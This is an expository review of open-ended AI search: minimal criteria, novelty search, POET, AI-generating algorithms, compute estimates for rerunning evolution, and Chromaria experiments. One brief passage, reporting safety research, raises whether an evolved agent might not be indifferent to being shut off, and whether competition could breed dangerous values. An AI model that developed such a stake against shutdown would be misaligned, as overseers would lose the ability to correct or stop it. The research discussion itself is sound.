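# Survival and reproduction criteria as engines of open-ended AI innovation

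## What open-endedness means and what a survival criterion does

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing new and increasingly complex things. Biological evolution is the standard example. It began with single cells more than three billion years ago, has since produced photosynthesis, birds and human brains, and is still going. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial life, a field that studies life-like processes inside computers, have tried to write programs with the same property. Some machine-learning researchers have since joined them, hoping that such a program might produce general intelligence, as evolution did. In many of these programs, as in nature, whatever survives long enough to reproduce leaves descendants, and everything else disappears. Researchers still dispute whether this survival criterion drives the innovation, or whether a search that favours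 new and interesting things would work as well.

In ordinary optimisation, a programmer defines a measure of success and the algorithm adjusts its candidate solutions until the measure stops improving. Kenneth Stanley, Joel Lehman and Lisa Soros pointed out in a 2017 O'Reilly article that most programs modelled on evolution also stop making progress. They run for a couple of days and then converge on a solution or get stuck, and even the ones built to diverge stop producing anything new fairly soon. This is partly because their domains are small. A robot has only so many interesting ways to walk. To go on for longer, a process would have to generate new problems as well as new solutions. Trees, for example, were a new solution to the problem of staying alive, and their leaves made the giraffe's way of life possible.

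The older term is open-ended evolution, which researchers later widened to cover processes that are not evolutionary, as *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) recounts. They have never agreed on what has to continue. Some care about novelty alone. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025), for example, requires only that a system keep generating novel structures or behaviours without falling into a fixed state or a cycle. The problem with novelty alone is that television static is always new but never interesting. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) uses that example, and excludes static by requiring that an observer be able to learn from what the system produces. As late as June 2026, *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) stated that no rigorous definition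 existed, then offered one. Whatever the definition, a computer run is finite, so the most anyone can report is that the system had not settled by the end of the run.

### Ranking and thresholds

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, each built from a genome, which may be a string of numbers or the wiring plan of a small neural network. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, splits the process into three steps: the program builds an organism from its genetic description, evaluates it, and then reproduces individuals, with variation, according to the evaluation. The cycle repeats for hundreds or thousands of generations. The variation comes from random mutations, which occur whether or not they help, so any direction has to come from the evaluation.

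The usual way to evaluate candidates is a fitness function, which scores how well each one does at some task. Fitness ranking favours candidates with higher scores. A minimal criterion is a pass-or-fail threshold for reproduction that treats all candidates who pass equally. Suppose five simulated robots each try to reach the exit of a maze and score up to 100 points for how close they get. Under ranking, the children of the top two scorers fill all five places in the next generation. Under a minimal criterion of 50 points, every robot that scores at least 50 has one child, and a lottery among those parents fills the remaining place.

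| Robot | Route | Score | Children under ranking | Children under a threshold of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | north corridor | 95 | 3 | 1 |
| B | north corridor | 90 | 2 | 1 |
| C | middle passage | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| D | south corridor | 55 | 0 | 1 |
| E | out through a gap in the wall | 20 | 0 | 0 |

After one generation of ranking, every robot descends from one that used the north corridor. Mutation may bring back the middle passage, but a mutant that takes it would immediately have to compete with scores of 90 and above, and new behaviors tend to score poorly at first. Under the threshold, three routes survive. The threshold also makes B's position more secure. If a newcomer scores 98, ranking drops B from the top two even though B performs no worse than before, while B's prospects under the threshold don't change.

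In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argued that all successful organisms meet the same minimal criteria of survival and reproduction, so natural evolution is better understood as a process that finds many ways of meeting those criteria than as a contest to meet them best.

The threshold's advantage in the toy example depends on where it is set. At 92 only A reproduces, which is harsher than the ranking, and at 10 everyone reproduces, so there is no selection. For this reason, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) treat strictness as adjustable in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, and report that increasing it has much the same effect as stronger selection pressure in a conventional algorithm. In their simulated world, Chromaria, the counterpart to my example's lottery is a queue that holds at most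 100 parents and removes the oldest when a newcomer needs the place. Limited room can still reduce variety through losses to age or bad luck, though these losses do not push the population in any particular direction.

Survival criterion is the wider term and covers any rule that removes whatever fails a test or bars it from reproducing. The test need not resemble survival in nature, where an organism has to live long enough to build a copy of itself. Soros and colleagues distinguish self-replication, in which an organism builds its own copy, from reproduction, which only requires that an offspring appear. In a simulation, the program can create that offspring as a reward. In Chromaria, for example, a creature gets to reproduce by settling on ground whose colours match its body.

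### Searching for what is new

Besides reducing variety, ranking by score can penalise the steps that lead to a solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer has to push their fingers further in to get free, but a score for the distance between the fingers would penalise that move. Lehman and Stanley call such a score deceptive. The push inwards is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable, often without resembling it. A precursor to wings is also a stepping stone, but an algorithm that selects for speed discards it if it does not yet help its owner move faster.

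Since nobody can list the right stepping stones in advance, Lehman and Stanley dropped the objective and rewarded difference. Novelty search selects whatever behaves most differently from what the search has seen before. The experimenter first chooses a description of behaviour, for instance the spot where a robot ends up, and every candidate becomes a point in the resulting behaviour space. The novelty of a candidate $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours in that space:

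$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$th-nearest neighbour, $\mathrm{dist}$ is a measure of behavioural difference that the experimenter adapts to the task, and $k$ is set by trial and error. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive, a store of past solutions from which a search can branch again. A candidate enters the archive when its novelty exceeds a set minimum. The archive keeps the search from drifting back to old behaviour and being rewarded for it again.

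Suppose the five robots finish 1, 2, 5, 9 and 14 metres from the north wall, the archive is still empty, and $k$ is 2. A's nearest neighbours are 1 and 4 metres away, so its novelty is 2.5. B gets 2, C gets 3.5, D gets 4.5 and E gets 7. E, which left the maze, ranks first, and A and B, the two best navigators, rank last. This ranking is sometimes useful, because E may have found a way round, but the space outside a maze is large, and a search can spend all its time there. Lehman and Stanley addressed this problem in 2010 by combining the two ideas. They required a robot to stay inside the maze to be eligible, then selected among the eligible robots by novelty. In this example, that rule removes E and puts D first.

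Quality diversity is a family of searches that keep the best solution found for each of many kinds of behaviour. Applied to the robots, it would keep A for the north corridor, C for the middle and D for the south, and drop B. Such a search periodically tests the offspring of one kind in the places held by others, since a stepping stone may come from any kind. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the general problem as a delicate balance between diversity and optimisation, because algorithms that only optimise often converge. Another option is to select for interestingness, where a person or a trained model judges whether something new is worth pursuing. That would deal with E more flexibly than a wall does, but the results would depend on the judge.

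### When the test itself evolves

In all these methods the maze stays the same. Coevolution removes that limit by evolving two or more populations whose members are tested against each other. The term is also used more loosely for rivals within a single population. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds evolved programs that steer simulated vehicles in a game of tag, and scored each one against opponents picked at random from the same population. Early programs played very poorly, then slightly better ones began to exploit the weaknesses of the rest. Such arms races do not always continue. Lehman and Stanley list the common failures: both sides settle for mediocrity, both cycle through the same strategies, or one gets so far ahead that the other can no longer learn from it.

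*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) introduced a method of the same name that replaces the contest with two thresholds. A maze solver may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one solver solves it. Wang, Lehman and colleagues note in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) that this rule immediately deletes a maze slightly too hard for every current solver, even if one could have learned it with a little practice. Their algorithm, POET, generates environments and trains an agent for each, keeping new environments that look learnable.

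POET is one of the models for what Jeff Clune calls an AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, an algorithm that learns how to produce general AI. Researchers judge whether such systems are making progress with statistics such as evolutionary activity, which counts how long and how widely evolved components persist in a population. Enhanced POET has its own measure, ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved.

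### The search's criterion and the agent's stakes

A survival criterion is the part of a search that determines which genomes the program managing the population copies and which it deletes. It is distinct from an agent's stakes, which are what the agent itself could lose, above all its continued existence.

The robot in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments has six rangefinders that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, four radar sensors that show the direction of the goal, and two outputs that turn and propel it. A different part of the software deletes solvers after the trial, so no solver can sense its deletion or prevent it by any combination of turning and moving. Deletion still shapes the lineage thoroughly over many generations.

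Chromaria separates the two levels even more sharply. A creature earns descendants by planting itself successfully, but it then stays frozen in place and does nothing more. Polyworld, an older simulation, is a harder case. Its creatures must live long enough to mate, and they can kill one another for food. Death happens inside the simulated world and a creature's behaviour can postpone it, so selection can favour creatures that avoid danger. This does not settle whether such a creature has anything to lose. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo distinguish systems that constitute their own identity, as all organisms do, from systems whose identity a designer imposes, such as the unit of selection in evolutionary robotics. A Polyworld creature seems closer to the second kind, since the programmer's code determines what counts as one creature and when it is dead.

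The criterion can still influence what an agent pursues. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish the explicit incentives of a search, such as surviving and reproducing, from the incentives that emerge in agents capable of learning. Human hunger and sexual desire arose because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people overeat and use contraception. An agent's incentives therefore match the rule that selected it only roughly, and one cannot infer them from the rule. Ecoffet and colleagues write that designers would have to find out, among other things, whether an evolved agent is indifferent to being turned off. The answer is plain from the maze solver's wiring, but it might not be for a more capable learner.

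### What different kinds of evidence can settle

In 2014 Soros and Stanley suggested, on theoretical grounds, four necessary conditions for open-ended evolution: a nontrivial minimal criterion, new individuals that create new ways of meeting it, individuals that control their own interactions with the world, and no built-in limit on their size or complexity. Experimenters can test these conditions, but the theoretical argument alone cannot prove that a system lacking one of them would stall.

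Testing what a survival criterion does requires a controlled experiment in which only one component changes. Soros and colleagues ran Chromaria fifty times from the same starting creature, for 350,000 reproductions each, with the reproduction threshold at three levels of strictness and in a control condition where every creature reproduced. Differences between those conditions are good evidence about what the threshold does in Chromaria. How far they apply to worlds with predators, scarce food or learning agents is much less certain.

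Long simulation runs test whether innovation continues or levels off, though no run, however long, can prove that it would never stop. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) starts from a grid of more than half a million random programs, each 32 bytes long, and lets them execute and rewrite one another for up to a million epochs. Programs that compute a specified function correctly get to interact more often. Each condition is usually repeated 100 times, which allows comparisons that a single long run would not.

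Systems in which a language model proposes changes to programs or judges which results are interesting can show whether open-ended search produces anything useful on tasks people care about. They are weaker evidence about survival itself, because the model has already learned a great deal of human invention from its training text, and it is hard to say how much the selection rule contributed to the result. Philosophical argument bears on what it would take for an agent to have stakes, and on whether a deleted agent has lost anything. More computing time will not answer those questions, but the claim that innovation requires stakes also implies a prediction about which systems will stall, which experiments can test.

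## The argument from natural evolution and the plan for AI-generating algorithms

The theoretical case for open-ended search rests on the fact that natural evolution, one such process, has already produced general intelligence. Researchers disagree about which parts of evolution a program should copy to do the same.

### Evolution as drift above a threshold

In their 2010 paper on revising the evolutionary computation abstraction, Lehman and Stanley modelled evolution as drift among all the organisms that meet the minimal criteria for reproduction. In biology, drift is change that accumulates by chance and not because it helps. The more familiar account attributes evolution's innovations to competition, in which better-adapted organisms displace worse ones.

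Chance can produce large and complicated organisms if there is a limit to how simple an organism can be. Suppose every lineage starts at the smallest workable size and randomly grows or shrinks by one unit at each step, but can never go below the minimum, so the lineages can only spread upwards. After 10,000 steps, the average lineage is about 80 units above the minimum, even though size never aided survival. The next 80 units take another 30,000 steps, because the distance grows only with the square root of time. Because this drift is so slow, Lehman and Stanley sped it up by combining the minimum threshold with novelty search.

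One difficulty for the model is that the threshold in nature moves. A gazelle fast enough to escape one generation of cheetahs may be too slow for their descendants, so predators and rivals can turn a "good enough" criterion into something close to a competition. Drift also explains an increase in size more easily than it explains an eye, whose parts have to work together.

### Two routes to general AI

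Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, used the same natural history to support a much larger plan. He called the usual approach to AI research the manual path. Researchers first discover the components that intelligence might require, such as memory, attention and ways of exploring, and then someone has to combine them into one machine. Clune listed several dozen candidates and said the list was far from complete. Combining them would be harder still, because a component may work well with some others but fail with different ones, and it is hard to tell which part is at fault. The attempts he cited had combined roughly six to thirteen components. He thought completing this work might take a dedicated team on the scale of the Apollo programme, whereas academic incentives reward small teams that publish a few papers a year.

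On the AI-GA path, an algorithm learns the components. Clune's evidence comes partly from the history of machine learning. In computer vision, researchers first tried to write whole systems by hand. Later they designed features such as edge detectors and let the program learn how to use them, and from about 2012 they let it learn the features too, which worked better. Clune predicted that learned components would also replace hand-designed ones in the machinery of machine learning. He expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term, but thought the AI-GA path more likely to reach general AI first. He was very uncertain about this, and argued that even a 1% to 5% chance would justify much more investment than the idea was getting.

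Clune's contrast between the manual path and AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) is hard to test. He allowed that the manual path might need only a few components, but added that a system that learns everything from a few basic principles would look more like an AI-GA. Large language models, which came to dominate the field after he wrote, don't fit either description well. They learn most of what they know using fairly few components, but people designed those components and wrote most of the text they learn from.

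### The three pillars

Clune divided the work into three pillars: architectures, learning algorithms and environments. The architecture of a neural network is its wiring plan. Animal brains consist of many specialised modules, and Clune thought it would be daunting to design anything similar by hand. Search programs had already found architectures that beat human designs on image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had spent years optimising for.

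The work on learning algorithms is called meta-learning, or learning to learn, and uses two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns a task. The outer loop measures how well it learned and adjusts what later agents start with, so that they learn faster. For animals, evolution was the outer loop, and learning during an individual's life is the inner one. The outer loop can be extremely wasteful as long as the learners it produces are efficient. Clune's group applied meta-learning to a common failure in which a network overwrites old skills as it learns new ones, and scaled the method to sequences of 600 tasks.

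Someone still has to choose the tasks, and Clune wanted an algorithm to do that as well. He considered generating environments the hardest and least studied of the pillars. Programs that play against copies of themselves generate their own opponents, and have mastered Go that way. But the rules and the board never change, so however much Go an agent plays, it won't learn to drive or write poetry.

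One option is to optimise environments for a chosen target. Clune's group trained one neural network to generate training images for another, which then had to recognise real handwritten digits. The generated images looked nothing like digits to people, but the second network learned four times faster from them than from real ones. Clune thought that optimising for a target would not produce general intelligence. He used an example from Stanley and Lehman, that bacteria could not be bred into people by selecting those with the highest IQ test scores, because they would all score the same. Even when scores vary, they can be misleading.

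Clune preferred an open-ended generator that keeps producing new environments and agents that can solve them, and he expected general AI to eventually appear among those agents. Such a generator needs a reward that determines which environments are worth creating, and Clune admitted that he did not know what it should be. Natural evolution offers little guidance, because nothing in nature selects environments for how well organisms learn in them. His favourite candidate would reward an environment if agents from earlier environments master it faster than agents that start from scratch, and if they still have something to learn there. The first condition excludes environments with arbitrary rules that have nothing in common with the others, and the second excludes those that are trivial or hopelessly hard. POET, his group's own first attempt, uses a simpler test of difficulty. Clune thought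 it likely that none of his ideas would work without changes.

### A plan without a survival requirement

Although Clune modelled AI-GAs on Darwinian evolution, he objected to people calling them an "evolutionary approach". The outer loop could equally use gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers step by step in the direction that improves a score. He also worried that researchers who had written off evolutionary methods would dismiss his idea too. Survival is not one of the pillars, and the plan does not require agents to die or to avoid dying. He mentioned ruthless competition mainly to warn that it might produce dangerous values, and separately asked whether evolving agents could suffer.

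He did want pressure to perform, and he thought novelty search lacks the competition that occurs within each niche, or way of making a living. Gazelles create a niche for cheetahs, for example, and faster cheetahs then replace slower ones. Quality-diversity algorithms imitate this competition, whereas Lehman and Stanley's 2010 model does not rank by performance, even within a niche.

Reduced to its premises, the argument from evolution runs as follows:

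1. Darwinian evolution, a simple process without foresight, produced human intelligence.
2. A similar process would produce it again with reasonable reliability.
3. Running such a process will take no more computation than people will have, provided that they leave out the unnecessary parts.
4. Researchers can work out which parts are unnecessary.

Nobody in this debate disputes the history. The other premises need more support.

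### Whether evolution would do it again

Clune called learning as much as possible "the only approach that we are certain can work", because it already has. That success shows that a blind process can produce general intelligence, but not that it usually would. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) explained that an observation selection effect prevents people from simply inferring the odds from their own history. Every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in $10^{1000}$.

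How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room is among the first ten. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. Heads guarantees a room in the first ten, while tails gives her only a 1% chance of one, so

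$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{first ten}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers, so before she learns her room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that the number is low cancels this out, and the two become equally likely.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the fact that humans evolved does not favour easy intelligence over hard intelligence, because evolved observers would see the same thing in both cases. The Self-Indication Assumption favours easy intelligence overwhelmingly, because easy intelligence would mean $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers like us. Someone who accepts this assumption should favour easy intelligence even if all other evidence pointed the other way by a trillion trillion to one, which is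 a very strong conclusion to draw from so little data. The same reasoning also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, given any nonzero prior probability. Anyone who finds these implications unacceptable needs evidence about how easily intelligence evolves that the selection effect does not undermine.

Some of this evidence comes from animals outside the human line, because our existence only guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use independently, and crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. Evolving a fairly capable brain from a primitive nervous system therefore probably doesn't require extraordinary luck. But the wormlike ancestor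 already had neurons, and nervous systems evolved only once, so their origin could have been a fluke. Also, no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, perhaps because humans occupied that niche first.

The timing of human evolution is also evidence about how many hard steps intelligence required. Suppose intelligence requires $n$ hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time $t$ is roughly proportional to $t^n$. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period $T$, the share that have done so by $t$ is therefore $(t/T)^n$. If Earth has about 1.1 of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, $t/T$ is 0.8. For seven steps, the share is $0.8^7$, or 21%, which matches the result Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson. For a hundred steps, it is about two in ten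 billion.

Earth's history is therefore hard to reconcile with hundreds of hard steps, but it is compatible with one or two steps of any difficulty. The physicist Brandon Carter even took the late arrival of humans as evidence that intelligence is rare. He reasoned that if intelligence typically evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves much earlier in our planet's life. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the lifetime of a star, so he concluded that intelligence most likely takes far longer than that to evolve.

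Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the Self-Indication Assumption strongly supports the premise that intelligence is not exceedingly hard to evolve, while the Self-Sampling Assumption gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. Clune's existence proof still holds, but this makes it a weaker basis for a forecast, because a programmer who copied Earth's conditions exactly might still need many attempts to evolve intelligence. Some of the luck that evolution may have had on Earth, such as a favourable geology, would hardly matter in a simulation, but a lucky design for the first neurons might.

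### How much computation evolution used

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated what it would take to rerun evolution by brute force. They counted neurons, reasoning that an engineer can skip the billions of years that went into cells and metabolism. About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, together they have $10^{24}$, which the estimate multiplies by ten to include all other animals. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, or FLOP) per second, depending mainly on how much detail each simulated neuron requires. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed $10^{16}$. Computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years, and at that rate even the low figure was about a century away.

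Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as great an impact as the Industrial Revolution. According to a 2022 summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra's "evolution anchor" assumed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any one time since the first neurons, and that the average one performed as much computation as a nematode worm. Her median estimate was about $10^{41}$ FLOP in total. Sustained for a year, Shulman and Bostrom's speeds add up to between roughly $10^{38}$ and $10^{51}$ FLOP, so Cotra's figure is towards the low end of their range. It was still about 17 orders of magnitude more than Google had used to train PaLM, a large language model of 2022.

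The forecast has not held up well. Cotra first chose 2050 as her median date and had moved it to 2040 by 2022. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* describes her estimate of the computation needed for general AI as seriously wrong. Holden Karnofsky defended her method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on the date. These problems with the forecast don't show that $10^{41}$ FLOP is a bad estimate of the computation evolution used, because Cotra gave the evolution anchor only 10% of the weight. A later recalculation put the upper bound at $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, a fifth of her figure and a small difference on this scale.

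The number is incomplete as an upper bound on the computation an AI-GA would need. It covers nervous systems but not the bodies and surroundings that a simulation would also have to compute. It also covers only one planet, and if intelligence rarely evolves, a programmer would have to run the simulations that fail to produce it as well.

There are also good reasons to expect that an engineered process would need less computation than natural evolution. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the continual competition between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid that waste and use abstract environments that take little computation to simulate. Shulman and Bostrom thought that the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and had no basis for choosing between those figures.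 They doubted that the savings would be large enough to support an argument that depends on rerunning evolution. Clune bet that they would be, with the help of faster computers, but he could not calculate the savings either.

### Which ingredient did the work

The saving depends on what a programmer can safely leave out, and one success is not enough to determine that. Life on Earth had death, reproduction, competition within niches, organisms that created opportunities for one another, an enormous population and a rich physical world, all at once. Any of these could have been essential or incidental. Clune acknowledged that nobody knows all the key ingredients. In their O'Reilly article, Stanley, Lehman and Soros were particularly doubtful about the usual account of selection, survival and competition. They called it "a poor fit for synthesis" because it helps people analyse evolution but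 does not help them write a program that keeps inventing.

A second success would help to narrow the list, and Stanley, Lehman and Soros suggested human culture as a candidate. Ideas in art and science build on earlier ideas, and people often pursue them without any practical problem to solve. This suggests that innovation can continue without a survival criterion once minds exist to carry it on. But evolution produced those minds, including their hunger, fear and curiosity, so culture cannot show that a process could do without survival from the beginning. The same article compares nature to birds, which are only one possible form of flight. The comparison makes other open-ended processes plausible, but it is persuasive largely because people have built aeroplanes.

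A harsh survival criterion might even hinder intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the ability to learn takes time to become useful, so an animal that will probably die young gains little from a better brain, which still uses more energy and slows its development in childhood. If this is right, how strict the criterion is could matter as much as whether there is one.

These disagreements lead to different predictions about a population that faces a threshold but no competition. If Clune is right about competition within niches, the population should become varied but remain mediocre at each way of life. If Lehman and Stanley are right, it should keep finding new ways to meet the threshold, and find them faster when novelty is rewarded. Natural history cannot show which account is right, because thresholds and competition have always operated together in nature.

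## Experiments with a threshold for reproduction in one population

A simulation can separate thresholds from competition, because the programmer decides whether creatures that pass a test must also outdo one another. Researchers have run such experiments since 2010. In the first, they used a threshold to solve known problems more reliably, and in later ones they tested whether a population stalls without one.

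### Novelty search above a threshold

Lehman and Stanley's 2010 algorithm, minimal criteria novelty search, selected for novelty among the robots that stayed inside the maze. A robot that meets this criterion but behaves like its neighbours can still lose its place to one that behaves differently, so the algorithm does not test the threshold on its own.

In two maze-navigation tasks, minimal criteria novelty search found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or a fitness function. Its advantage over plain novelty search should depend on how much of the behaviour space is irrelevant to the task. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen estimated this share for four mazes in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms*, counting an area as irrelevant if a robot did not need to cross it to reach the goal. The share was about 30% in a standard hard maze, 85% in one with narrow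 corridors, and 99.5% in one with no outer wall.

These tasks have a known exit, so they measure problem solving rather than open-endedness. Designers also usually derive the criterion from the task, which gives the search more information about the goal than plain novelty search has.

The threshold can also stop evolution at the start, because if no individual in the first, random population passes, none can reproduce. The experimenter may first have to evolve a suitable ancestor by some other method. Gomes and colleagues describe another solution: keeping failed individuals in a second population and selecting them by how close they come to passing.

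Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014), in *PMCNS*, avoided the problem by starting the threshold at the lowest possible fitness score and raising it as the population improved. On two tasks with swarms of simulated robots, this worked better than fitness-based evolution, plain novelty search and a simple weighted sum of novelty and fitness. But a year later, Gomes and colleagues summarised two comparisons of the rising threshold with the weighted sum and described their performance as very similar. There is better evidence for mixing novelty with performance than for using a threshold to do it.

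A rising threshold is also partly like a ranking, because whether a robot passes can depend on how the others score. If the program sets the threshold at the median score, the threshold in the earlier example of five maze robots is 60. Robot D, which scored 55 and passed when the threshold was 50, now fails only because other robots scored higher.

### Chromaria and the four conditions

Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, wanted to study a world with no exit to find. The four conditions that they consider necessary for open-ended evolution, on Earth or anywhere else, are in full:

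1. Individuals have to meet a minimal criterion before reproducing, and this criterion must be nontrivial.
2. New individuals, as they evolve, must create new opportunities for meeting the criterion.
3. Individuals themselves must decide how and where they interact with the world.
4. The potential size and complexity of individuals' bodies and behaviour must have no limit in principle.

The first condition is meant to stop the population from degenerating into trivial behaviour. It also implies that the first individual must pass the reproduction threshold, as the first cell on Earth did by being able to reproduce. The second is needed because a designer could not write an endless series of tasks, so evolution has to supply them. The third follows from the second, because a program that assigned each creature to a place would have to know in advance which of the new opportunities suited that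 creature. The fourth leaves room for complexity to grow.

Soros and Stanley deliberately left fitness ranking off their list of four conditions because it risks discarding stepping stones. They did not claim that the four conditions are sufficient.

Chromaria is a simulated world designed to satisfy all four conditions. Each creature's body is a coloured picture, which evolves together with the neural network that steers it. In the 2014 version, a creature starts at the centre of a white world with coloured borders. It has a compass and a grid of 100 colour sensors at its front edge. Its network controls turning, speed and when to plant itself, which it can attempt only once. The program sorts the pixels of the body and of the ground under the sensors into eight colours, calculates each colour's share of the body and of the ground, and adds up the differences between the two. The attempt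 succeeds if the total is below 1.

Suppose a creature is 40% black, 30% blue and 30% magenta, and tries to plant on a border that is half blue and half magenta. The differences are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which total 0.8, so it succeeds. A creature that is 80% black and 20% blue would fail there, with a total of 1.6, but it could plant on the first creature's body, where the total is 0.8. Successful bodies stay in the world permanently, so each one can make new colours viable, which is how Chromaria meets the second condition. In the runs with a magenta and blue border, there were no mostly black creatures at the start, but they came to encircle the middle of the world.

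To remove the second condition, Soros and Stanley prevented the creatures from sensing one another, so that only the original border and background could match. They did five normal and five altered runs, each lasting 50,000 reproductions, in each of two worlds with different border colours. The population spread out and diversified in every normal run and in none of the altered ones. To measure variety of behaviour, they recorded each creature's position ten times and calculated how much positions varied across the run. The average variance was 1,273 in normal runs and 380 in altered runs in one world, and 1,579 and 625 in the other.

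The difference is large, but the alteration partly guarantees it. If creatures can plant only where the border and background allow, successful ones have to follow similar paths, so a measure based on positions will show less variety. The alteration also made the creatures' surroundings look much simpler, which could have reduced the variety of behaviour by itself. Soros and Stanley said the outcome makes sense, and presented it mainly as a demonstration of how to test such conditions.

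The 2014 paper tested only the second condition, and a later experiment on strictness tested the first. Neither experiment removed the third or the fourth. The fourth would be particularly awkward to test, because a cap on complexity makes no difference until a run reaches it. Soros's doctoral dissertation, *Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (2018), brought together the conditions and a set of Chromaria experiments. Soros described the work as the first systematic attempt to test such a framework in an artificial world.

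Other researchers have proposed different lists. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) presents several, including requirements for selection and for niches that arise within the system, and notes that researchers keep having to refine them as new evidence appears. *Biomaker CA* (2023), which introduced a simulated world of plant-like organisms, says it is still unclear whether the four conditions are necessary or sufficient. Chromaria can't settle this, because a condition may be essential there due to some feature of that world, such as its lack of predators, but unnecessary in another.

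### How strict the threshold should be

In the strictness experiment, Soros and colleagues used a slightly different version of Chromaria, in which creatures start on top of their parents and cannot plant during their first 25 time steps. Twenty runs required an 87.5% colour match, as in 2014, ten required 95%, and ten required 75%. In ten control runs, every creature had a child whatever it did. Each run took five to seven days.

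These percentages make the thresholds sound stricter than they are. They are based on a scale of 8, but two sets of shares can never differ by more than 2 in total. The 87.5% threshold requires a total difference below 1, which means that creature and ground must have more than half of their colour in common. The 95% threshold requires more than 80% in common, and the 75% threshold requires only some.

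Every 250 reproductions, the program sorted the current parents into 216 bins by the red, green and blue in their bodies and counted how many clusters the occupied bins formed. It also recorded how many bins the population had occupied by the end of the run, and how often creatures planted successfully.

| Threshold | Runs | Average number of colour clusters | Bins occupied over the run, out of 216 | Planting success |
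|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (95%) | 10 | 1.34 | 51 | rose |
| Moderate (87.5%) | 20 | 2.24 | 178.5 | rose |
| Forgiving (75%) | 10 | 8.59 | 216 | rose |
| None | 10 | 12.16 | 216 | fell to zero |

Under the strict threshold, the world changed only slightly in 350,000 reproductions and remained mostly magenta, blue and white. Creatures still learned to use the few signals available, for example by turning left at a magenta and blue edge and then planting on white. The moderate threshold let the population explore far more colours, but the added colours made the ground harder to interpret, and some creatures ignored the ground and steered by compass. The forgiving threshold produced the widest range of behaviour.

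Without a threshold, creatures drifted along simple paths or crashed into walls. Eventually none tried to plant, although the program would have allowed any attempt. Visible change stopped in all ten control runs, and Soros and colleagues concluded that a minimal criterion is necessary for open-ended evolution.

The control runs support a narrower conclusion. They did at least as well as any other runs on the colour measures, so the claim that they stagnated depends on planting success and on how the worlds looked. But planting is the skill that the threshold selected for, and a skill tends to decay when mutations that break it are not selected against. The worlds also looked frozen partly because creatures that never try to plant leave no body behind, even though they reproduce and the colours of the breeding population stay varied.

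The control shows that a population can lose a difficult skill if reproduction doesn't depend on it. A fitness ranking for planting might also have preserved the skill, but the experiment had no runs with a ranking, so it doesn't show that a threshold is necessary.

Planting success roughly doubled under all three thresholds, so comparing them is more informative about strictness. The comparison suggests that a very easy test is enough to prevent decay and that a harder one mainly reduces variety. Some of this is true almost by construction, since relaxing a rule about colour permits more colours. All fifty runs also started from the same creature, so the best level of strictness might be different for another ancestor, let alone another world.

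### Choosing a threshold

A designer has to choose what the test for reproduction requires and how strict it is. Soros and Stanley recommend a task that involves interacting with the world, and the first creature must be able to do it. They used novelty search to find their own first creatures. Nobody has a formula for how strict the test should be, so a designer would have to try several levels from the same starting point, along with a control in which every creature reproduces.

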